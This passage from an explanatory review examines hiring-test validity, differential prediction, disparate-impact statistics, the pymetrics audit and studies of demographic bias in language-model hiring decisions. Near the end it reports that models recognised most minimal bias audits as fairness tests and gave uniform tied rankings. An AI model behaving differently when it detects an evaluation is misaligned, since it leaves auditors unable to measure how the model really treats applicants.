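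Reviewers of the literature had been mixing up these two situations. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, which in practice come from predictive studies, where U can be large. Reviewers averaged the U values they had and applied the average to every study, including the concurrent ones. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary, cited more than 6,500 times, gave 0.51 for cognitive ability tests, 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues revised these to 0.31, 0.33 and 0.42, which moved structured interviews to the top of the list. They admit to having used and taught the faulty practice themselves.

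Raising 0.31 to the older figure of 0.51 with the first formula would require a restriction of about U = 1.8. U would be roughly that large if the employers in the old studies had typically hired the top 40 percent on the test and looked at nothing else.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, if the original hiring method correlated above about 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten. This might happen when a firm replaces one vendor's ability test with another's, but they think it implausible that the old studies were like that on average. Researchers generally do not know how closely a firm's original hiring method matched the test being studied, so neither side can settle the matter from the data. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they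 lacked a sound basis for one, and they accept that an uncorrected figure is probably a little low. So 0.31 is a cautious estimate for those old jobs, but there is no longer a good case for 0.51.

The figure may be even lower for today's jobs. Griebie and colleagues found an average observed correlation of 0.16 across 113 studies from this century, or 0.23 after both corrections. They suspect that the older data came mostly from manufacturing, and that employers now also judge people on qualities such as teamwork, which ability predicts less well. At 0.23, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above another has about a 57 percent chance of performing better on the job.

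Validity at any one employer can be far from these averages. Structured interviews average 0.42, but the middle 80 percent of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Biodata, meaning scored questions about a person's history, averages 0.38, but the lower end of its range is 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer it. Employers also combine methods, and the average validity across many possible combinations of five common ones fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 when Sackett and colleagues used the new figures. Ability tests are still the best-supported choice for predicting who will do well in long and expensive training, though as of 2023 nobody had rechecked those results for the same error.

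Newer products often have no such figure. In *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023), 565 paid volunteers played two short games, one of mental arithmetic and one of rotating shapes, and took a conventional ability test. The researchers then fitted a model to predict the test score from how someone played. The game score correlated 0.5 with the ability test and 0.68 with the game score from a second attempt. The researchers, some of them affiliated with the vendor HireVue, cited the old figure of 0.51 to support using such tests in hiring, but none of their four studies compared game scores with job performance. If the games predict performance only through what they share with the ability test, their validity would be about 0.5 × 0.31, or 0.16. It could be higher, but only a study with job outcomes could show that.

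### Differential prediction

A test can predict well across all employees and still mislead about some of them. The standard check goes back to Anne Cleary's work on college admission tests in 1968. The researcher collects scores and outcomes for two groups and fits

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

Y is performance, X is the test score, and G is 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. The coefficients mean the following:

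- b0 is the expected performance of a member of A who scores 0.
- b1 is how much expected performance rises with each extra point, in group A.
- b2 is how much better or worse a member of B does than a member of A when both score 0.
- b3 is how much steeper or flatter the line is for group B.

At any score X, the predicted outcomes for the two groups differ by b2 + b3X. Researchers usually rescale the test so that 0 is an average score, since otherwise b2 is the difference at a score nobody gets. If b2 and b3 are both zero, one line fits everybody. If b3 is zero and b2 is negative, the lines are parallel and group B's is lower. An employer who uses group A's line for everyone then expects too much of group B, which psychologists call overprediction. If b3 is negative, the same increase in score predicts a smaller improvement for members of B than for members of A. Any difference between the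 two lines is called differential prediction.

It is tempting to read a nonzero b2 as proof that the test relates to performance differently in the two groups, but an unreliable test produces one by itself. Say that one extra unit of true ability raises performance by 0.4 in both groups, with no other difference between them. Group A's average ability is 0 and group B's is −1, and the test's reliability within each group is 0.8. The best estimate of someone's true ability is then 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average, as in statistical discrimination. Multiplying by 0.4 gives the expected performance:

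- group A: 0.32 × score
- group B: 0.32 × score − 0.08

So b2 is −0.08, although the relation between ability and performance is identical. The slope is also 0.32, not the true 0.4.

American researchers have repeatedly found this pattern when comparing White test-takers with Black and Hispanic ones, in jobs and in universities. The slopes are usually similar, and a common line tends to overpredict how well the lower-scoring groups will do. Many testing specialists take this as evidence that the tests are not biased against those groups, and by Cleary's check they are right.

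However, a pass mark turns away a larger share of group B's good workers than of group A's, even though the test overpredicts group B's performance on average. In the example, the groups differ by 1.0 on the test but by only 0.4 in performance, because much of what makes people good at the job is not on the test. Among people who would do the job equally well, members of group B therefore score about 0.87 lower on average than members of group A.

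Critics also doubt that the studies could have detected much else. Herman Aguinis, Steven Culpepper and Charles Pierce argued in 2010, using a large set of computer simulations, that the usual procedure tends to exaggerate differences in b2 and miss real differences in b3. Sample sizes explain much of the second problem. Suppose the test's slope is 0.32 for group A but only 0.16 for group B, and the firm has data on 200 members of A and 40 of B. The firm would have about a 16 percent chance of getting a statistically significant b3, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the slopes are equal. Reliably detecting the gap of 0.08 in the worked example would take about 2,750 people in each group. Christopher Berry, one of Sackett's co-authors, and Peng Zhao reanalysed the evidence in 2015 with methods meant to answer these criticisms, and still found that ability tests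 overpredict African Americans' job performance.

More data would not correct bias in outcome ratings. If supervisors rate members of group B 0.2 lower than their work deserves, the whole 0.2 goes into b2. A test that actually underpredicts group B by 0.1 will then seem to overpredict it by 0.1, and the regression cannot reveal the mistake because the ratings are its only measure of performance. Researchers can avoid this problem only by using outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as the cashiers' speed or the Army's checklists, but those cover only part of most jobs. A vendor has the same problem when it trains a model on employees whom managers have named as strong performers.

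### Personality from a photograph

A personality test that needs only a photograph would be very cheap, because anyone can upload one in a second. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, estimated Big Five traits from the faces of 96,000 MBA graduates. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where two of the authors teach, the researchers trained a neural network on photographs of people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, then ran it on the graduates' LinkedIn pictures. The graduates had never taken a personality test.

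The resulting scores predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools and their pay, seniority and moves between jobs. Extraversion was the strongest predictor of pay and seniority. Conscientiousness was associated with faster pay growth, especially among men, and with staying longer in a job. The scores were only weakly related to grades and admission tests, so they added information beyond those measures. Overall, they predicted career outcomes about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did.

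That last comparison is a reason for caution. Race also predicts pay, but that doesn't justify hiring by race. Pay and seniority are poor outcomes for validating a hiring test because the people who decide them have seen the employee's face. If looks reveal nothing about character but managers tend to promote people who look outgoing, a network that has learned what "outgoing" looks like will still predict promotions, and a firm that hires with it will repeat the managers' prejudice. The study may also have detected some real personality. It suggests that genes and hormones could shape both face and character, and that people grow into the way others treat them. The career data cannot separate these explanations from favouritism. A study could do so by comparing face scores with measured job performance, rated by someone who never saw the person.

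Photographs also reflect choices about clothes, lighting and expression. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov made this point in 2017 about a study that claimed to recognise criminals from their faces. In the study's published examples, the "criminals" were frowning and the others were smiling faintly. Applicants who knew that a network was scoring their photographs would learn to smile the right way, and the correlation found among people who did not know this would no longer hold.

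It is also unclear how much seeing applicants adds to knowing what they said. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, recorded 646 Americans answering six interview questions for a fictional management traineeship, and trained psychologists rated their personalities. AI models given only the transcripts reproduced the ratings well, and adding sound and video improved the results only modestly.

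Guenzel and colleagues say their study should not be read as support for using face-based scores in employment decisions. They warn about statistical discrimination and about judging people on something they cannot easily change. Someone who spent years becoming more organised would get no credit for it if their face stayed the same. HireVue stopped using a related method, analysing applicants' facial expressions, in 2020, according to a correction to Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, though Just Security gives the date as 2021 and mentions a public outcry. The correction also withdrew a claim that the feature had penalised autistic people, for which there was no evidence.

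### Tests that overlap with a diagnosis

A questionnaire can measure a real and stable trait that is also a symptom. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says this is true of tests sold by Aon, a consulting firm that claims to give more than 30 million assessments a year. In May 2024, the ACLU sent the Federal Trade Commission a *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* about three Aon products: a personality test called ADEPT-15, a video interview tool built on it, and a cognitive game called gridChallenge. The ACLU had already filed charges with the EEOC, the federal employment discrimination agency, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant who had to take two of the tests. Both filings make allegations and are not findings against Aon.

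One ADEPT-15 question asks applicants how much they agree that they have difficulty telling how someone feels from their face, according to HR Dive. *Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors 'Ignore' Disability Bias* (Cullen, 2024) reports the ACLU's claim that some items, including one on comfort in large groups, match those on the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a common self-assessment for autism. The ACLU also says that the "positivity" and "composure" scales give lower scores to people with depression or anxiety. Both federal agencies were investigating at the time.

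Aon replied by email that its assessments follow industry best practice, EEOC guidelines and professional guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. Aon did not address the overlap in the part of the reply that HR Dive quoted. Its marketing is harder to defend, because Aon told applicants that online assessment left "no possibility of bias", which no test developer can promise.

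Aon has also described a case in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to others. This is weak evidence about autistic candidates, because "disability" also covers conditions such as back pain and hearing loss, and autistic applicants may choose not to report a disability. The ACLU cites Aon's own research on gridChallenge, in which Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial people scored lower on average than white people. A gap in averages does not show how well the game predicts job performance for each group. To establish that, Aon would need to compare scores with job performance within each group.

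In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California branch asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, mainly over Emotify, a test in which job applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. It also alleges that the test probably amounts to a medical inquiry, which the law restricts before a job offer. The announcement gives no pass rates for autistic applicants, so the harm is still an inference from the test's content.

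Criteria Corp's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020), which predates the complaint, presents the company's evidence for the test. In the face-matching part, applicants have three seconds in each of 30 rounds to decide whether a word fits a facial expression. The whole test has a retest reliability of 0.77 over two weeks and correlates well with other tests of emotional intelligence, so it measures something consistently. The evidence that what it measures matters at work is much weaker. Criteria reports "strong correlations" with workplace outcomes, but the figures are −0.19 with agreeing that one has a lot of conflict at work and −0.12 with finding stressful events hard to get through. At −0.19, about 56 of every 100 people in the top half on Emotify would be in the lower half for conflict, compared with 50 by chance. Both outcomes are self-reported, each based on responses to a single statement.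 Criteria refers readers to customer case studies for more evidence.

Another of its validation results is directly relevant to the ACLU's complaint. People who did better on the part about managing emotions scored slightly lower on the stress section of the Depression, Anxiety and Stress Scale, a mental health questionnaire (a correlation of −0.13). Criteria treats this as evidence for the test. An applicant with an anxiety disorder could fairly object to the test because of this result, although a correlation that small would affect few decisions.

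Whether such a test is justified depends on the job analysis. A nurse on a psychiatric ward may need to read faces quickly, but someone who repairs servers probably does not. The regression check will rarely settle the question for autistic applicants, because a firm with data on 300 employees, 2 percent of them autistic, has only six people from whom to estimate b2. Suppose those six score one standard deviation lower on the test than their colleagues but do the job just as well. With a slope of 0.2, the test underpredicts their performance by 0.2, while the standard error of an average over six people is about 0.4. The firm would not detect the problem in its data and would go on rejecting autistic applicants who could do the work.

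## Testing for unequal treatment and unequal selection rates

An employer with only six autistic employees can't learn much from their performance ratings. Counting who gets through a screening step is easier, because every applicant gets a result right away. Auditors test for disparate impact by comparing the selection rates of groups of real applicants. They test for disparate treatment by giving a model copies of one application that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, sex or disability. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, if a model ignores names but marks down gaps in a work history, changing "Anna" to "Peter" will not alter its answer, but women will get through less often if more of them have taken time off to raise children.

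### Comparing selection rates

Suppose 80 men and 40 women take a test for a job, and 40 of the men and 12 of the women pass. Their selection rates are 50 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.60. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 US guidance. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) describes the rule as an initial screening tool, so failing it does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

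The gap might also be luck. The usual check is the two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the share of all applicants who passed, which is 52 / 120, or 0.433. This makes z equal to 0.20 / 0.096, or 2.08. If men and women had the same chance of passing, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5 percent of the time, so by convention this gap is statistically significant.

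At a firm half the size, 20 of 40 men and 6 of 20 women pass. The ratio is still 0.60, but z is only 1.47, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14 percent of the time. This does not clear the smaller firm, because if next year's results are the same, the combined figures for the two years will match the larger firm's and z will rise to 2.08.

Neither the ratio of pass rates nor the z-test is reliable on its own. If 20 men and 20 women apply and everyone has a 50 percent chance of passing, one sex's pass rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's in about 46 percent of rounds. The z-test can mislead when groups are large. With 100,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 50 and 49 percent give a z of 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and the gap hardly affects anyone's chances. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona,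 therefore reports the ratio, the significance test and the group sizes together. For small samples it uses Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly instead of assuming a bell curve.

The same audit calculates a ratio for each transition in a seven-stage process. An employer should also calculate one for the whole process, because small gaps at each step compound. Three steps with a ratio of 0.9 each would all pass the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio would be 0.73.

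The ratio doesn't measure how well anyone can do the job. But according to *Facets of Disparate Impact*, employers have discarded tests that failed the rule, whether or not the tests were objective, to avoid an investigation.

### How the pass mark drives the ratio

The impact ratio depends on both the test and the pass mark. In the earlier example, groups A and B have average scores of 50 and 45 and a standard deviation of 10, so d is 0.5.

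| Pass mark | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio | d at which the ratio would be 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The test and the applicants are the same in every row. The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster the further it is from its average, and a mark of 60 is one standard deviation above group A's average but one and a half above group B's. The last column shows that at a high mark, a small difference between the groups is enough to reach the threshold. With a d of 0.14, a random member of A outscores a random member of B only 54 percent of the time, yet an employer who takes the top 16 percent of group A would be right at the threshold.

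The low pass mark is more harmful than its ratio of pass rates suggests. Group B fails at nearly twice group A's rate, 31 percent against 16, and with 200 applicants in each group z would be 3.5. Comparing failure rates instead of pass rates would lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data.

A vendor's promise that its test satisfies the four-fifths rule therefore means little unless the vendor also states the pass mark. Employers with many applicants per place are most at risk of failing the rule, because they set high pass marks. If a company with 10,000 applications for 100 places set a mark that 1 percent of group A could reach, the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's would be about 0.24.

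### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of a hiring algorithm's real selection rates examined pymetrics' games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each record includes pymetrics' result for the application, either "recommend" or "do not recommend". Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

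In aggregate, the results look fine. The models recommended 58.3 percent of White, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier published aggregate figures that also gave no reason for scrutiny.

However, an aggregate ratio can hide unequal selection rates within each job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be doctors, and another 100 men and 100 women apply to be nurses. A model recommends 60 men and 30 women as doctors, and 30 men and 60 women as nurses. Overall, it recommends 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1, but within each job the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5.

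Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. For example, suppose one job takes 10 percent of applicants and another takes 80 percent, with no difference between the sexes in either. If 80 of 100 women apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and 100 men do the reverse, 24 women and 66 men are selected, and the pooled ratio is 0.36. Bommasani and colleagues argue that each position needs its own calculation, which is also how the US guidelines work. New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow a vendor to merge data from many employers.

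They recalculated the ratio for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so they applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the positions flagged.

- For Black applicants, 82 of 772 positions (10.6 percent) failed, with a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap. These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.
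- For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3 percent) failed. They received 14.7 percent of applications from Asian applicants, and 18.5 percent of Asian applicants applied to at least one.

Without the correction, the shares of failing positions would be 17.6 and 8.5 percent. If everyone who applied to the failing positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through. Black women were even more exposed, because the 8.5 percent of positions that failed for them drew 43.8 percent of their applications. Sex alone made little difference, with 1.75 percent of positions failing for women and 0.1 percent for men.

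Grouping similar jobs by occupation hid most of these disparities. The ratio then fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Pymetrics tries to remove such gaps before a model is used, and the earlier audit by Wilson and colleagues found that the company had trained all seven models they inspected under a constraint against adverse impact. A likely reason gaps appeared anyway is that a model balanced on the vendor's sample of players can lose that balance on the people who apply for a particular job. An employer would have to keep checking for gaps after the model is in use.

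The study has large gaps. About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, since positions with too few reports dropped out of the analysis. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the estimated share of positions that fail could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who do not. Only 16 percent of applicants were known to live in the United States, so much of the analysis applies an American standard to people elsewhere.

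There was also no measure of validity, so nobody knows whether the applicants the models turned down would have done the job well, or whether another model would have chosen equally good workers with a smaller gap. The records stop at the recommendation, so they do not show whom the employers interviewed. The findings are good evidence of unequal selection rates, which was the question, but they cannot show that the models were unjustified.

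### Rejection by every employer

Because so many firms used one vendor, the records also show what happened to people who applied to several of them. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got "do not recommend" from all four. That figure would have been about 3 percent if each position had independently turned away the average 41.8 percent of applicants. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent failed at all ten. Bommasani and colleagues put the 4 percent figure in their summary, but it describes only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The 10 percent figure covers roughly 3,600 people. Of all applicants, 84 percent applied only once.

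One vendor can produce such a pattern in two obvious ways. Employers sometimes share a model, so an applicant to two of them gets the same score twice. This was rare, although 42 models served more than one company. More often the models differed but used the same evidence, because pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and applies them to each new application. An applicant who played badly one evening because they were tired would be scored on those results for most of a year.

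Some people may be rejected repeatedly because they really are weaker candidates, whom any set of sensible employers would turn down. Bommasani and colleagues try to answer this objection with data from a field experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that data, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for the firms to agree on. A better comparison would follow real applicants through several unrelated screening systems.

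The researchers also ran a simulation that would be impossible with human recruiters. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models. The scoring worked for 939 of them. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11 percent, though a recommendation means only that a recruiter may read the application. No one applies for 495 jobs, so in a more realistic version each person could apply only to models that shared applicants with the ones they had really faced, which came to 145 models on average. A person had to apply to 25 of these to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

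*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out the case that it is worse for one person to lose ten times than for ten people to lose once each, even though the number of jobs is the same. It uses the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa's phrase "algorithmic blackballing" and mentions a man who learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same algorithm, which seemed to have picked up on his mental health condition. On this argument, people shut out in this way could reasonably reject the arrangement, provided that a feasible alternative with few drawbacks would reduce total exclusion and not just move it to other people. That condition might not be met if the shared model is much more accurate than the alternatives, because using a variety of models would then make decisions less accurate. The pymetrics data cannot show how large that loss would be.

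Choosing different vendors may not solve the problem if the vendors' products rely on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that when models share biases, some groups are rejected by every employer more often than others. Bias varies more among human employers. In the field experiment, the gap between Black and White applicants varied widely from firm to firm, so an applicant who met prejudice at one company could often find less at the next.

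### Changing only the name

Economists developed matched applications to test whether people treat applicants unequally. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The method is even better suited to testing language models, because a researcher can show a model thousands of pairs in a day.

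In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models act as hiring managers. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. They showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview.

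Only the pairs with two different answers say anything about the name. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs out of 24,024. The White name got the yes in 953 and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

χ² = ( |953 − 443| − 1 )² / ( 953 + 443 ) = 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap for human recruiters that Gao and colleagues cite from Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment.

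Every later model, from 2024 to 2026, showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.0 points for a small Llama model from Meta. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the study cannot show that its whole generation favoured White men, but the later models came from eight companies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also finds that five models gave higher scores to Japanese-style résumés with female names.

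Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. If a model selected 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of the other, the ratio would be 0.94. But the matched test has a stricter standard than the selection-rate test. The two candidates are identical except for their names, so any consistent difference in outcomes comes from the name.

### What training does to the gap

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue ordinary text. Instruction tuning, or alignment, then uses curated examples and feedback to make it follow requests and behave acceptably. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten pairs of models that differed only in the second stage, to find out which stage produces the preferences. In all, they tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's qualifications,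 sex, race and disability status.

Across the tuned models, women were 13 percent more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8 percent more likely to be chosen than White ones. Disabled candidates were 6 percent less likely to be chosen than others. According to the paper, tuning increased the advantage of women by 396 percent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent and the disadvantage of disabled candidates by 152 percent.

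These percentages are large because the starting values were small. Working back from the paper's estimates, the advantage for women rose from about 3 percent to 13, the advantage for Black candidates from about 2 percent to 10, and the penalty for disability from about 3 percent to 8. The pre-trained models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, so their choices were closer to random than to fair. Tuning raised the weight on every qualification by between 235 and 352 percent. The preferences for women and Black candidates grew only a little faster than the weight on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew more slowly.

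Wang and colleagues also compare the tuned models with human employers in earlier experiments. The employers gave Black candidates 32 percent fewer positive responses than White candidates, and disabled candidates 41 percent fewer than others. They favoured women by 4 percent. Switching from a human screener to a model might therefore reduce discrimination against Black and disabled candidates but increase it against men.

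The reason disability differs is less certain. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related part of the tuning data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open data. Text advocating equal standing was 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 percent rarer than for race. This is consistent with the results, but three groups in one model family are weak evidence for a causal claim.

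### Résumés without names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested in Singapore whether an employer could avoid these problems by deleting names from résumés. They wrote 100 résumés without names, one for each of 100 local job advertisements, and made 40 variants of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The additions suggested that the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay candidate might list Malay among their languages and volunteer at a mosque.

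All 18 models accurately inferred the candidates' ethnicity and sex, scoring at least 0.92 on ethnicity and 0.91 on sex, where 1 is perfect. One model that the researchers examined closely inferred ethnicity from the candidates' languages alone, and sex mostly from their activities and hobbies.

When a model had to choose between a variant and the plain résumé, Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, and Indian candidates did worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, Chinese men again ranked first on average by number of top scores, and Malay women ranked last. The order was fairly consistent across models, but the effect was modest, with the best and worst groups differing by about 6.5 percentage points in how often they won the direct comparison. Asking a model to explain itself before it decided did not reliably narrow the gaps, which were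 slightly larger on average.

Some of the added details could matter for a job. Belonging to a robotics club is relevant to an engineering job, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement does not ask for it. Tan and colleagues answer that the ranking of groups stayed similar across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, and that they had excluded advertisements requiring a particular language. When only the language differed, all four models tested still chose the Chinese version most often. This is convincing evidence that deleting names is not enough, but the details are deliberate stereotypes, and most real résumés would give a model fewer clues to the applicant's group.

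### Identity or wording

Résumés by men and women differ in style as well as in name, so an audit that changes both cannot show which one affected the model. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. It turned each of 2,484 public résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. The versions had identical work history, education and skills, but differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases, so that a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". Five models, acting as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert, suggested a salary for each version.

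Every model, in both roles, gave the male version a higher average salary, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. The effect of race was inconsistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups, and Llama did so in none.

Next, the researchers took 300 résumés and varied the phrases independently of the name, title and pronoun, giving some men the "female" phrases and some women the "male" ones. The phrases raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronoun had a significant effect in only four of the eight, where they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. For GPT-4o-mini, they had no detectable effect in either role.

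So a good part of the apparent sex gap was a reaction to words that both sexes could use. Whether that part is unfair depends on the job. Someone could defend paying a technical lead more than a people manager, but it is harder to defend paying people more for using the word "decisive" than for using "empathetic". The models in this study are old by late 2026, and OpenAI has already retired GPT-3.5, so the exact percentages will not carry over to current products.

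### Why the audits disagree

Audits of American-style applications mostly find that models favor women and Black candidates, but the Singapore study finds that they favor men from the majority group, and the salary study finds higher pay for men. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, suspected that these results conflict partly because auditors ask the question in different ways. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, answered yes or no, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, well within chance.

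Being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to reverse the racial gap, but Vohra and Ravikiran then found that they had mistakenly put the Black and White names in that part of the study on different applications. When they corrected for this, the effect fell from 0.32 points to 0.01.

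Their experiment also shows that some audits cannot detect bias. The models ranked the four applications as ties every time when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When prompted afterwards to identify the purpose of the request, they labelled it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the models rarely identified the request as a test, and only those rankings were informative.

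To check that their method could detect discrimination, the researchers planted disparities in the data. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Their result therefore rules out large gaps in hiring more firmly than small ones, and it rules out gaps less firmly in decisions about loans and patients. Employers who commission an audit should ask for the same check, because an audit that finds no bias may have been too weak to detect it.

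Studies also differ in how realistic their prompts are. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10 percent of candidates. Models from several companies then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates. Strict instructions, like high pass marks, may bring out gaps because a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat people differently. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive or communal vocabulary in a job posting triggers gender effects, and that inclusive or culturally coded language triggers racial ones.

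Auditors also signal group membership in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of signal across 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law: a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label such as "Black male". The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but at only 0.66 between different signals for the same group. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users under some signals and disadvantage them under others. A result based on names, like that of Gao and colleagues, therefore may not hold for applicants whose writing reveals their background.

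Tests on small samples can flag chance differences as well as real ones. *AgentFairBench* (2026) calculated impact ratios from matched names for 34 combinations of model and task. One ratio, 0.774, fell below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, in a hiring task where the model chose 50 percent of candidates with White male names and 64.6 percent of those with Black female names. *AgentFairBench* has only 24 invented profiles and warns that ratios can easily fall below the threshold at that size.

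Even a reliable average can hide unequal treatment, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly one million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the evaluative language shifted at the extremes, in ways that made decisions unstable in both directions. An audit of averages could miss this. The Llama model with the 3.0-point preference for Black names is another example. Gao and colleagues report that its answer depended on the name in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, or 15 percent. The Black name won about 2,180 of these pairs and the White name about 1,460, so about two in five of the candidates who lost out because of their names had a Black name.

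## Reducing a disparity: weights, cut-offs, debiasing and separate norms

An employer whose hiring process rejects far more of one group than another can narrow the gap by using a different test, weighting the results differently, moving the pass mark, training its model to avoid the gap, or scoring each group against its own average. US law has banned the last method in hiring since 1991. The other methods often close only part of the gap.

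### Other weights

For decades, industrial psychologists described a trade-off between validity and diversity. Cognitive ability tests seemed to predict job performance better than almost anything else, but in the US, Black applicants typically scored about one standard deviation below White applicants. An employer that gave the tests less weight would hire more Black applicants, but its hires would apparently perform less well on average.

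Suppose an employer uses an ability test with a validity of 0.31 and a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, and the two scores correlate at 0.30. The gap between groups A and B is a d of 1.0 on the test and 0.25 on the interview (an invented figure). The employer puts both scores on the same scale and adds them up, with weight w on the test and 1 − w on the interview. For the total score,

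validity = ( 0.31w + 0.42(1 − w) ) / D

d = ( 1.0w + 0.25(1 − w) ) / D

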